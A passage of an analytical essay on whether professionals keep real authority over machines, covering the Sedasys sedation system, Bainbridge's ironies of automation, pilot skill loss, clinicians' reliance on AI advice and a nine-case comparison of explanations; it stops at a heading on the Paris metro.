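The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) opposed Sedasys before the FDA's panel and welcomed the agency's refusal to approve it. The society argued that the machine lacked safety data and could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anaesthetists also had a financial interest, as Americans spent an estimated $1.1 billion on anaesthesia services for colonoscopies in 2009.

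When approval looked likely, the society switched to pushing for restrictive guidelines. After the approval, it set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision and training, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA’s Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, one of the committee's leaders, said in 2015 that he did not see the machine as a threat to the specialty, and was preparing to try it at his own hospital when the company withdrew it.

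The anaesthetists' safety argument had some merit, because propofol can turn moderate sedation into general anaesthesia within minutes. But that doesn't mean every healthy patient needs an anaesthetist in the room. *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) describes a study of more than three million colonoscopies in which patients with anaesthesia services had a 13% higher risk of complications. One possible reason is that deeply sedated patients can't complain of pain when the doctor pushes too hard. The study was observational, however, so patients who got an anaesthetist may have differed from those who didn't.

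#### One hospital's year with the machine

The best record of Sedasys in ordinary use comes from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,677 colonoscopies there between September 2014 and August 2015. Two patients needed help breathing, given through a mask, for less than a minute. The doctor called an anaesthetist for one of them, but the patient recovered before the anaesthetist had to step in. The team recorded no serious injury from the sedation.

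Patients sedated by Sedasys went home after 31 minutes in recovery, compared with 46 minutes for patients given the older drugs the year before. The nurses were anxious at first but became the machine's strongest supporters. Five of the researchers had worked as consultants for Sedasys, and the study had no figures for complications in the earlier group. Still, there were no serious sedation injuries in 2,677 procedures, so the true rate for similar patients is probably below about 0.1%.

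### Why Sedasys failed

By May 2015 four American hospitals were using Sedasys. That month Ethicon began a recall because some disinfectants had damaged the plastic of the machine's control units, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class (ICIJ, *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. It told Ready that safety concerns had played no part in the decision, and said it wanted to invest in products with better prospects. It was also cutting about 3,000 jobs in its medical device business, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

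The anaesthetists' campaign against Sedasys probably mattered most before 2013, when it supported the FDA's caution and helped to delay the machine. But the FDA had its own evidence of deep sedation, and the ASA had stopped trying to block Sedasys before hospitals could buy it. Many accounts still treat the anaesthetists' opposition as central to the machine's rejection. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) cites their campaign as one reason for the slow sales. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, an American government summary, lists their opposition beside the machine's narrow use and limited functions.

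Sales outside the United States are also hard to explain by American lobbying. European and Canadian regulators approved Sedasys in May 2010, but Lin and colleagues write that nobody had used it in routine practice before their hospital began in September 2014. The company may have chosen to wait for the American market.

#### A machine that did too little

The restrictions on Sedasys undermined the main reason for buying it. Clinics could not use it without an anaesthetist on site, and hospitals that had one already had someone who could give propofol. However, a single anaesthetist on call could cover several rooms that had the machines.

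The anaesthetists Mahmoud and Mason (2018) blame the product itself in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*. They say the machine could reduce sedation but not deepen it, its dosing was too slow for short examinations of the upper digestive tract, and moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. The trial partly supports them, since staff gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies with Sedasys. But doctors in the trial and at Virginia Mason were more satisfied with Sedasys than with the older drugs. Doctors who were used to having an anaesthetist and a fully unconscious patient may have judged it differently.

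#### Who saved and who paid

The promised savings depended on whether a hospital had been using anaesthetists for sedation. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, and newspapers compared this with anaesthesia fees of up to $2,000. But only about half of American colonoscopy patients had an anaesthetist in 2013. Nurses sedated the others with cheap drugs, so for those patients Sedasys was an added expense.

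Virginia Mason had used the older drugs before Sedasys, and switching saved it more than $14,000 a month in overtime for recovery staff. It did about 3,100 colonoscopies with Sedasys that year, so it saved about $54 on each, well below the machine's cost per use. A hospital would have had to fit in more patients to make up the difference. Apfelbaum also doubted that Sedasys would be cheaper than an anaesthetist once a hospital had paid for the disposable parts.

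Where Sedasys did replace an anaesthetist, the clinic would have paid for the machine, but most of the saving would have gone to insurers and patients, who paid the anaesthetist's separate bill. Some gastroenterologists would also have lost income, because they shared in the profits from anaesthesia. The FAA had faced a similar problem with its automation plan, which would have cost the agency money while the airlines got the savings. Lin and colleagues thought that machines like Sedasys would be more likely to succeed if insurers paid one fixed price for the whole colonoscopy, since the clinic would then keep what it saved.

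These payment arrangements explain the weak sales better than the lobbying does, because they still applied after the ASA had softened its position. Their effect can't be completely separated from that of the FDA's restrictions, though, because more clinics might have found Sedasys worth buying if they had been allowed to use it with no anaesthetist in the building. The company also gave hospitals less than two years to get used to the machine.

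After Virginia Mason lost Sedasys, its doctors and nurses did not want to go back to the old drugs. Late in 2016 they began giving propofol with ordinary programmable pumps, using the same dosing and safety rules as Sedasys. A nurse and the gastroenterologist now controlled the pump, and the work did not go back to the hospital's anaesthetists. The team had treated more than 200 patients this way by the time Lin and colleagues wrote their report.

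## What happens when authority is kept only on paper?

When the FDA approved Sedasys in 2013, it required someone in the room to watch the patient's sedation and do nothing else. The rule depended on that person noticing trouble and knowing how to respond. Thirty years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why people who only watch often fail to do this. People who work with a reliable machine every day can lose the practice, knowledge and attention they need to make the final decision, even if the law still leaves it to them.

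### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and an operator waited to take over. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including many emergencies.

Taking over from a computer in an emergency calls for more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may have only a beginner's skill when taking over. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often.

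The operator also doesn't know what the process is doing at that moment. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over after an alarm has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Watching more closely helps little. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A colonoscopy is usually short enough for that, but a night watch at sea lasts longer. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens and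 can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge expected some of the damage to appear when the first supervisors of automated plants were replaced. Those supervisors had once run the plants by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which their successors would never have had. She argued from a few earlier studies and didn't measure how quickly skills fade or how often people fail when they take over from the machines. Later researchers have measured some of this in pilots and doctors.

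### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, nearly three-quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers took away the automation in stages and supplied a copilot who carried out orders but did not point out mistakes.

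The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the aids switched off. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below its minimum altitude.

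In another test, the researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong and disabled the system that would have alerted the crew to the fault. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should have, but only five added thrust. Half set off the warning at least four times before resolving the problem. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar faults.

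About every two minutes during normal flying, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow the flight while the computer navigates. But less able pilots may be more easily distracted, and 16 pilots are too few to settle the question. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much automation had weakened them.

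### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an A330, stalled over the Atlantic in June 2009 after a similar airspeed failure. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot switched off at 35,000 feet when the speed readings failed. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes earlier. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled.

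The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recovered. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning later stopped because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected it. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose enough to restart the warning. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected and had to work out what was happening from confusing displays. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

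The pilots had full legal authority, and the controls still responded to them. Like the Royal Majesty's officers, they did not understand the state of their craft, but they had minutes to work it out instead of more than a day. The accident is weaker evidence that pilots lose skills. The BEA found that neither copilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so they may never have had those skills. An airline can overlook such a gap in training for years when the autopilot nearly always works.

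### Endoscopists with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so this share, called the adenoma detection rate, is a standard measure of skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards. All 19 were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma without AI fell from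 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of about one in every 17 patients examined. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

However, a change in the patients could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

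The results with AI switched on also suggest that something besides skill had changed. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. If AI helps doctors find adenomas and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen, unless the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the software's help.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one hospital in Japan for three years. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, tested 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone.

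| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked without AI | On days when it was off | In rooms that did not have it | After the researchers had removed it |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 28.3% before and 27.2% after for experienced doctors, 31.9% and 36.3% for inexperienced ones |

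Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken doctors' attention only while they are still using it for other patients, and that the effect wears off. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between using AI and working without it, and their detection held up. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose because they had never relied on the software. Their detection rate did not rise when they had it.

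The reassuring studies also have weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. An editorial on the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the doctors in that study were experienced. The Japanese team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions. The Polish result is a reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but it does not establish that AI made them worse.

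### How often do professionals follow wrong advice?

A professional can also keep every skill and still defer to a machine that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These figures do not give the rate to expect in a clinic, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient depended on the ratings.

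A machine can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez reports a small study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers the AI had failed to mark, they typically caught 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI.

Professionals resist wrong advice from an AI better when they have already committed to an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 65% of the time. In a dermatology task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the figure was about 85%. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*,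 found 80% across ten datasets from medicine and other fields.

Participants did worse in some studies that presented the advice first. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The tasks differed, and the higher figures count only people who already knew the right answer, so the order probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

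Some apparent deference to a machine is a mistake the person would have made without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 57% of the cases where it erred. But physicians who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake in 40% of such cases, and the difference could be due to chance.

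Citing sources can make wrong advice much more persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They checked the evidence, as a careful supervisor should, but the AI had selected it. The AI still helped overall, leading physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

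Training does not reliably prevent the problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet deliberate errors in the AI's advice still made their reasoning worse. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the problem is not limited to machines.

Many professionals instead trust machines too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts and distrusted sound advice. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with correct advice accepted it only 34% of the time.

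### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 was one of her examples, because much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

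A crash in Arizona in March 2018 fits her account fairly well. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on an operator behind the wheel. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

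Only the operator, the nearest human, was criminally charged and punished, as Elish's theory would suggest. But the operator had some control. Investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone and would probably have had time to react if watching the road. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators from becoming complacent. Bainbridge had described this weakness 35 years earlier, so the operator's lapse was predictable.

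Most of the blame for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes eventually fell on the manufacturer. After the first crash, Boeing's public statements emphasized the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions, and some American politicians later questioned the training of foreign pilots. But the second crash and the flight recorders pointed to MCAS, and Boeing's internal messages showed that employees had misled the FAA about it. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

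The evidence helps explain the different outcomes. A camera inside the Uber car had filmed the operator looking down, while the MAX investigators had two matching accidents and documents pointing to the manufacturer. Without the second crash, the Lion Air crew might have been blamed much more. The moral crumple zone is therefore a real risk for people with nominal authority, but two cases cannot show how common it is.

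### Signs that a final say still works

An inspector can look for effective authority before anything goes wrong. One sign is that people override the machine and are sometimes right to do so. A count of overrides is not enough, because it doesn't show how many were right. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and participants overrode 30.5% of its advice. Only about a third of those overrides (9.7 / 30.5) rejected wrong advice. Random overrides would have rejected wrong advice a quarter of the time, so the participants' judgement added little.

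Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with AI and testing their skills without it, but notes that researchers still have to validate both measures. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a real system that failed more often, so any test with deliberate errors should take place in a simulator.

Whether people have enough time to act is easier to check, because an inspector can measure how long they take to understand a problem and respond, then compare that with how long the problem allows. Bainbridge thought failures that unfolded in seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. In slower failures, operators could gain time with responses they had practised until they no longer had to think about them.

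People also need some information that does not come from the machine they are checking. Bainbridge favoured wiring the most important displays directly to the instruments, so that a computer fault could not affect them. A second human opinion can serve the same purpose. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. Decisions would be right about 4.5 percentage points more often than when one person decided after seeing the AI's advice.

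That gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first 47% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice and decided for themselves kept their correct answer in 80% of such cases. Separate judgements improve accuracy overall, but they are a poor safeguard when the main danger is a rare but serious machine error.

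Regular practice leaves records that an inspector can read, such as hours worked without the machine and scores in unaided tests. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The experiment by Casner and colleagues suggests that practice should include unfamiliar faults and keeping track of the situation, as well as handling the controls. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they have the fewest chances to take over.

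Finally, people must be able to refuse the machine without suffering for it. The law may not make this easy, since Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. Employers' attitudes matter too, and an inspector can ask what happened to the last few people who refused. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Those operators were able and willing to override the computer, but an inspector who visited while the managers were there might have seen no overrides.

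## What predicts whether reserved authority holds?

An inspector can check whether a captain or a doctor can overrule a machine today, but it is harder to predict whether they will still be able to in ten years. People in these professions give several explanations for why they have gained or lost authority. A comparison of nine cases from ships, aircraft, control centres and hospitals shows that some of these explanations are incomplete.

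### Eight explanations

Each explanation leads to a different expectation:

- Time: machines take over decisions that people are too slow to make.
- Performance: machines take over once they have shown that they do that exact task well.
- Separability: a machine can take a task that splits off cleanly from the rest of the job, so that everyone knows when its part begins and ends, and who recovers if it fails.
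- Liability: whoever must answer for mistakes keeps the decision.
- Money: authority moves when the people who pay for the machine also get the savings.
- Opposition: professions keep what they organise to defend.
- Role: professionals let in machines that extend their work and keep out machines that replace them.
- Accidents: a public disaster settles the matter by showing whether to trust the person or the machine.

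The table compares these with what happened. "Transferred" includes decisions that went to other people as well as to machines, because ship captains lost most of theirs to offices ashore.

| Case | Time to decide | Machine's record on the task | Splits off? | Who answers for errors | Money | Organised opposition | Extends or replaces | Public accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
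| Shore control of ships | Days for cargo, minutes for danger | Mostly people ashore, not machines | Trade yes, safety no | Owner and master | Owners pay and gain | Weak | Replaces, in trade | Favoured the master | Trade transferred, safety kept |
| Envelope protection | Seconds | Good if sensors work | Yes | Captain, and maker for defects | Little direct saving | Some | Extends | Pointed both ways | Transferred at hard limits, nominal in the MAX crashes |
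| Flight engineer | Mostly minutes | Long | Yes | Captain and airline | Airlines pay and gain | Strong | Replaces | None decisive | Transferred |
| Second pilot | Seconds at worst | None for noticing a failing pilot | No | Captain and airline | Gain doubtful | Strong | Replaces, in the cruise | Ambiguous | Kept |
| Collision advisories | About 35 seconds | Good, with nuisance alerts | Yes | Pilot and airline | Airlines pay, no saving | Weak | Extends | Favoured the machine | Transferred |
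| Automated separation | Minutes | Simulations only | No | Government | FAA pays, airlines gain | Weak | Replaces | None | Kept, with prediction absorbed |
| SMART | Hours | Short | Yes | Government | FAA pays, airlines gain | Some | Extends | None | Absorbed |
| Surgical robots | Seconds to minutes | Poor for ROBODOC; da Vinci makes no choices | Bone milling yes, most surgery no | Surgeon and hospital | Hospitals pay; they and surgeons gain | Weak | Extends | ROBODOC lawsuits | Kept with da Vinci, absorbed with ROBODOC |
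| Sedasys | Seconds to minutes | Good, but not against anaesthetists | Partly | Clinicians and hospital | Clinics pay, insurers gain | Strong | Replaces | None | Kept |

Several entries are judgement calls. For example, a pilot who dislikes hard limits would disagree that they extend a pilot's abilities, and the two remaining pilots took over part of the flight engineer's work.

### Performance and separability

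Performance and separability together best explain the outcomes. A machine's choice replaced a professional's in three cases: hard flight limits, the flight engineer's panel and collision advisories. In all three, the equipment did the specific task well and the task had clear boundaries. A collision advisory, for example, begins with an alarm and ends when the aircraft are clear of each other and the controller takes over again.

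Where either condition was missing, people kept the decision. Nobody could show that equipment would notice a failing pilot as quickly as a colleague does, or say who would separate the aircraft if AERA 3 stopped working in a crowded sector. Flow planning can be handled apart from separation fairly easily, but SMART began operating only in September 2026, and managers still decide whether to use its recommendations.

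A machine needs to be tested on the exact job it would take over. Sedasys did well against nurses giving older drugs, but nobody had compared it with the anaesthetists it might replace. With MCAS, people's lives depended on the software coping with a false sensor reading, and Boeing gave it control of the tail before anyone had shown that it could.

Hard limits fit this explanation poorly. Airbus built them into the A320 based on analysis and flight tests, before airline service had produced most of their record. Building a good record also requires permission to operate, which two-pilot jets had and single-pilot cruising lacks, so performance partly reflects earlier decisions by regulators.

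### More time does not always help the professional

Time pressure alone does not determine which decisions machines take over. A few seconds can matter in five of the nine cases, but the machine's choice became binding in only two: hard limits and collision advisories. People kept the other three decisions because no machine could do the work well enough, or because nobody wanted to buy one that could.

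Captains had days to choose a cargo, but they still lost that choice to owners with a telegraph. Extra time may protect a professional from a machine but expose them to a superior, because a slow decision can wait for someone in an office. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised in April 2026 that new software would let controllers resolve a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes, according to Travel Tomorrow. Duffy described the controller getting the notice and changing the flight path. But two hours before a conflict, the aircraft may be in another controller's sector or still at the gate, and a planner or manager could make the change just as well.

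### Money and opposition

Money better explains whether a machine gets bought than who makes the decisions afterwards. Owners who paid for telegrams got better cargoes, and airlines that bought two-pilot jets saved a salary on every flight. Sedasys and single-pilot cruising offered buyers no gain as clear.

Two cases don't fit. Airlines bought collision avoidance equipment because governments made them, although it saved them nothing directly. As with AERA, the FAA pays for SMART and airlines gain, but the agency cancelled the equipment for AERA and has put SMART into service. One difference is scale, as SMART's contract is worth $875 million, about an eighth of the Advanced Automation System's planned cost. The airlines that stand to gain were also uneasy. Days before the launch, they still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out'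 revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

The strength of organised opposition is a poor guide to who won, although opposition secured delays and better terms in several cases. It was strong in three cases. Pilots' unions failed to keep the flight engineer but kept the second pilot, and Sedasys was withdrawn after anaesthetists had stopped trying to block it. Controllers had no union for most of the 1980s, when AERA was under development, yet they still separate aircraft.

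Critics may oppose a machine for reasons unrelated to protecting anyone's authority. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports the objection that SMART will not solve bigger problems with air traffic control. Someone who objects on these grounds could be satisfied with every limit on the system and still oppose buying it.

### Professions lose decisions to machines they welcome

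All four kinds of machine that extended a professional's work came into use: envelope protection, collision avoidance, SMART and surgical robots. Of the five changes that replaced people, only shore control and the removal of the flight engineer lasted. Whether a machine helps or replaces the professional therefore predicts fairly well whether it comes into use.

Whether a system threatens jobs is a bad guide to whether the professional keeps the decision. Pilots gave up the choice between climbing and descending to a system that they regarded as a last defence, and the A320's limits were introduced to get the most out of the aircraft. In both cases pilots kept their jobs but lost one decision. A union that asked only about jobs would have missed both transfers, though that might not have been a mistake, since they probably made flying safer.

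### Accidents and liability

Überlingen is the clearest example of an accident that settled who decides. European and American guidance already put the collision avoidance system ahead of the controller, and the disaster mainly led ICAO to make that a worldwide rule the following year.

Accidents have also strengthened human authority. Shipping disasters led governments to protect the master's judgement, and after the MAX crashes pilots regained the power to stop MCAS by pulling on the control column. An accident can also support arguments both for and against automation. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into a mountain, killing 150 people. Opponents of single-pilot flying can cite the crash as a reason not to leave a pilot alone, while supporters of automation can reply that a human pilot caused it.

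Liability hardly varies between the cases, so it can't explain why they turned out differently. A captain is responsible for the flight in both a Boeing with soft limits and an Airbus with hard ones. The American government pays for controllers' negligence and would presumably have paid for AERA's mistakes too. Liability might matter more for a machine that worked with no responsible professional nearby, but none of these machines did.

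### What employers took without a machine

One explanation from the sociology of work is that employers can shrink a professional's autonomy by changing pay, staffing, training and discipline. The table captures this explanation badly because these changes don't require a machine.

*The vulnerability of quasi-professional experts* (Fraher, 2016) examined American airline pilots after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when several airlines went bankrupt and others merged. Major airlines employed 50,167 pilots in 2000 and almost 11,000 fewer by 2010. Pay fell by an average of 56% while hours rose by 20%. Bankruptcy judges voided union contracts, which let airlines move flights to cheaper regional companies.

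Fraher, a former airline pilot, surveyed 127 captains and copilots in 2010 and 2011 and interviewed 33 of them. They described "pilot-pushing", meaning pressure from managers to do things they thought unsafe:

- Managers questioned pilots who called in sick.
- They persuaded captains to carry less fuel, which leaves less room for delays or bad weather.
- At one airline, mechanics would come out to a faulty aircraft only after the pilot had formally refused to fly it.
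- One captain reported being fired for refusing an unsafe aircraft, and had not found another flying job.

Section 91.3 still made each of these captains the final authority over the aircraft, but the airlines reduced their practical ability to use it. Less fuel gives a captain fewer places to divert to, and a tired captain has worse judgment. One returning pilot's course on the 737 had shrunk from six weeks to four. The pressure also divided crews. A copilot who asked for extra fuel on a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago recalled the captain replying that anyone who didn't like the plan could get out of the cockpit.

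This is good evidence that employers can weaken a profession's authority while the law and the controls stay the same. It doesn't show that employers weakened it more than machines did, because Fraher didn't measure automation. The pilots also volunteered through a union's online forum, and 46% of them had been laid off, so they had more reason than most to be angry.

Other cases also make it reasonable to suspect employers before machines when a professional's discretion shrinks, though nobody has directly compared their effects. Owners and charterers, not navigation equipment, took over the captain's commercial decisions. Airlines chose to cap engine thrust below what the aircraft's certificate allowed. The FAA sets the staffing targets that determine how many aircraft each controller must watch.

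The share of American doctors affiliated with a hospital system rose from less than a third in 2012 to about half in 2025, according to government figures cited in the Pacific Research Institute's *How Government Policy Is Consolidating the Practice of Medicine* (2026). The institute campaigns for free markets and blames government policy for the change. Affiliation gives an employer or parent organisation the means to limit a doctor's discretion, though it does not prove that the doctor has lost any.

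### The clinic in the pharmacy

Companies can also take work from a profession by hiring other people to do it. From about 2000, American pharmacy chains and supermarkets opened small clinics where nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) treat sore throats, ear infections and other minor complaints. Doctors' organisations objected. Galperin (2020), in *Organizational Powers*, treats these clinics as a case of doctors losing jurisdiction through a contested innovation. In an earlier thesis, *Organization-bound professionalism*, Galperin (2012) asked how a firm can enter a market that an exclusive professional licence is supposed to close.

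Part of the explanation is that the companies hired people who already had their own licences and picked tasks that were easy to separate from doctors' other work. Treating a short list of common complaints takes little equipment, and the nurse can send anything unusual to a doctor. Doctors kept the difficult cases, which fits Abbott's view that professions can safely lose routine work. But the companies, rather than the nursing profession, chose the list, the prices and the opening hours.

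The law still limited how far the companies could go. In Massachusetts, clinics in shops needed several waivers to open because the state's standards were written for much larger premises. A University of Pennsylvania study reported by Medical Xpress (2017) found a net increase in retail clinics after a state eased its limits on nurse practitioners. *Scope-of-Practice Laws for Nurse Practitioners Limit Cost Savings*, which analysed insurance claims from 2004 to 2007, found that the same kind of limits reduced the savings. Start-up costs, which were higher than investors had expected, also held the companies back. Some chains closed or cut back, and others reached agreements with the doctors' organisations.

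### Abbott, labour power and performance

Abbott's theory explains well who gets the work around a machine. Pilots and flight engineers fought over the third seat before equipment made it unnecessary, and gastroenterologists and nurses would have gained the work that Sedasys took from anaesthetists. The theory explains less about collision advisories, where pilots and controllers both gave up a choice and no rival profession gained it. Captains also lost most to their employers, which are not a profession.

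On a labour-power account, authority follows bargaining strength. This fits Fraher's pilots, whose autonomy shrank when the courts voided their contracts, but it fits the events of 1981 badly. That year the government destroyed the controllers' union, yet its plan to automate their main task collapsed. The pilots' union, meanwhile, lost the flight engineer's position even though it was strong enough to threaten a national walkout.

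Performance alone does not easily explain whether clinicians or machines get to make decisions in hospitals. Surgeons adopted robots for hernia repairs without clear evidence of better results, and hospitals passed over a sedation machine that had done reasonably well.

Each of the three accounts is strongest on a different question, so they conflict less than they seem to. Performance and separability largely determine which decisions a machine can take. The rivalries Abbott describes help explain who gains or loses when it takes them. Bargaining strength affects how quickly the change comes, on what terms, and how much room professionals have to use the authority they keep.

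### How much nine cases can prove

Eight explanations can form 28 pairs. With only nine cases, and some room for judgement in filling in the table, at least one pair was likely to fit well by luck. Separability is especially easy to see in hindsight. The flight engineer's work looks separable now, but in 1980 the pilots' union argued that it would pass to the two remaining crew members.

The cases are not independent either, because six of the nine come from aviation, where the same few regulators, manufacturers and unions appear repeatedly. All nine come mainly from rich countries or from international bodies that those countries strongly influence. A machine like Sedasys might have been received very differently in a country with few anaesthetists.

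Some possible explanations also tend to occur together. Every machine that met strong opposition would have replaced people, so we cannot use these cases to separate the effect of the threat to jobs from that of the campaign against the machine. The decisions that must be made fastest often have the clearest limits, since an emergency that lasts half a minute has an obvious beginning and end.

The evidence also leaves out many failed machines. Sedasys is well documented because the FDA published its reasoning, and ROBODOC because patients sued, but most abandoned machines left no such record. The documented cases understate the importance of performance if engineers quietly dropped many machines that performed badly, and the power of opposition if professions blocked good ideas before anyone built a prototype.

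### A check on the Paris metro

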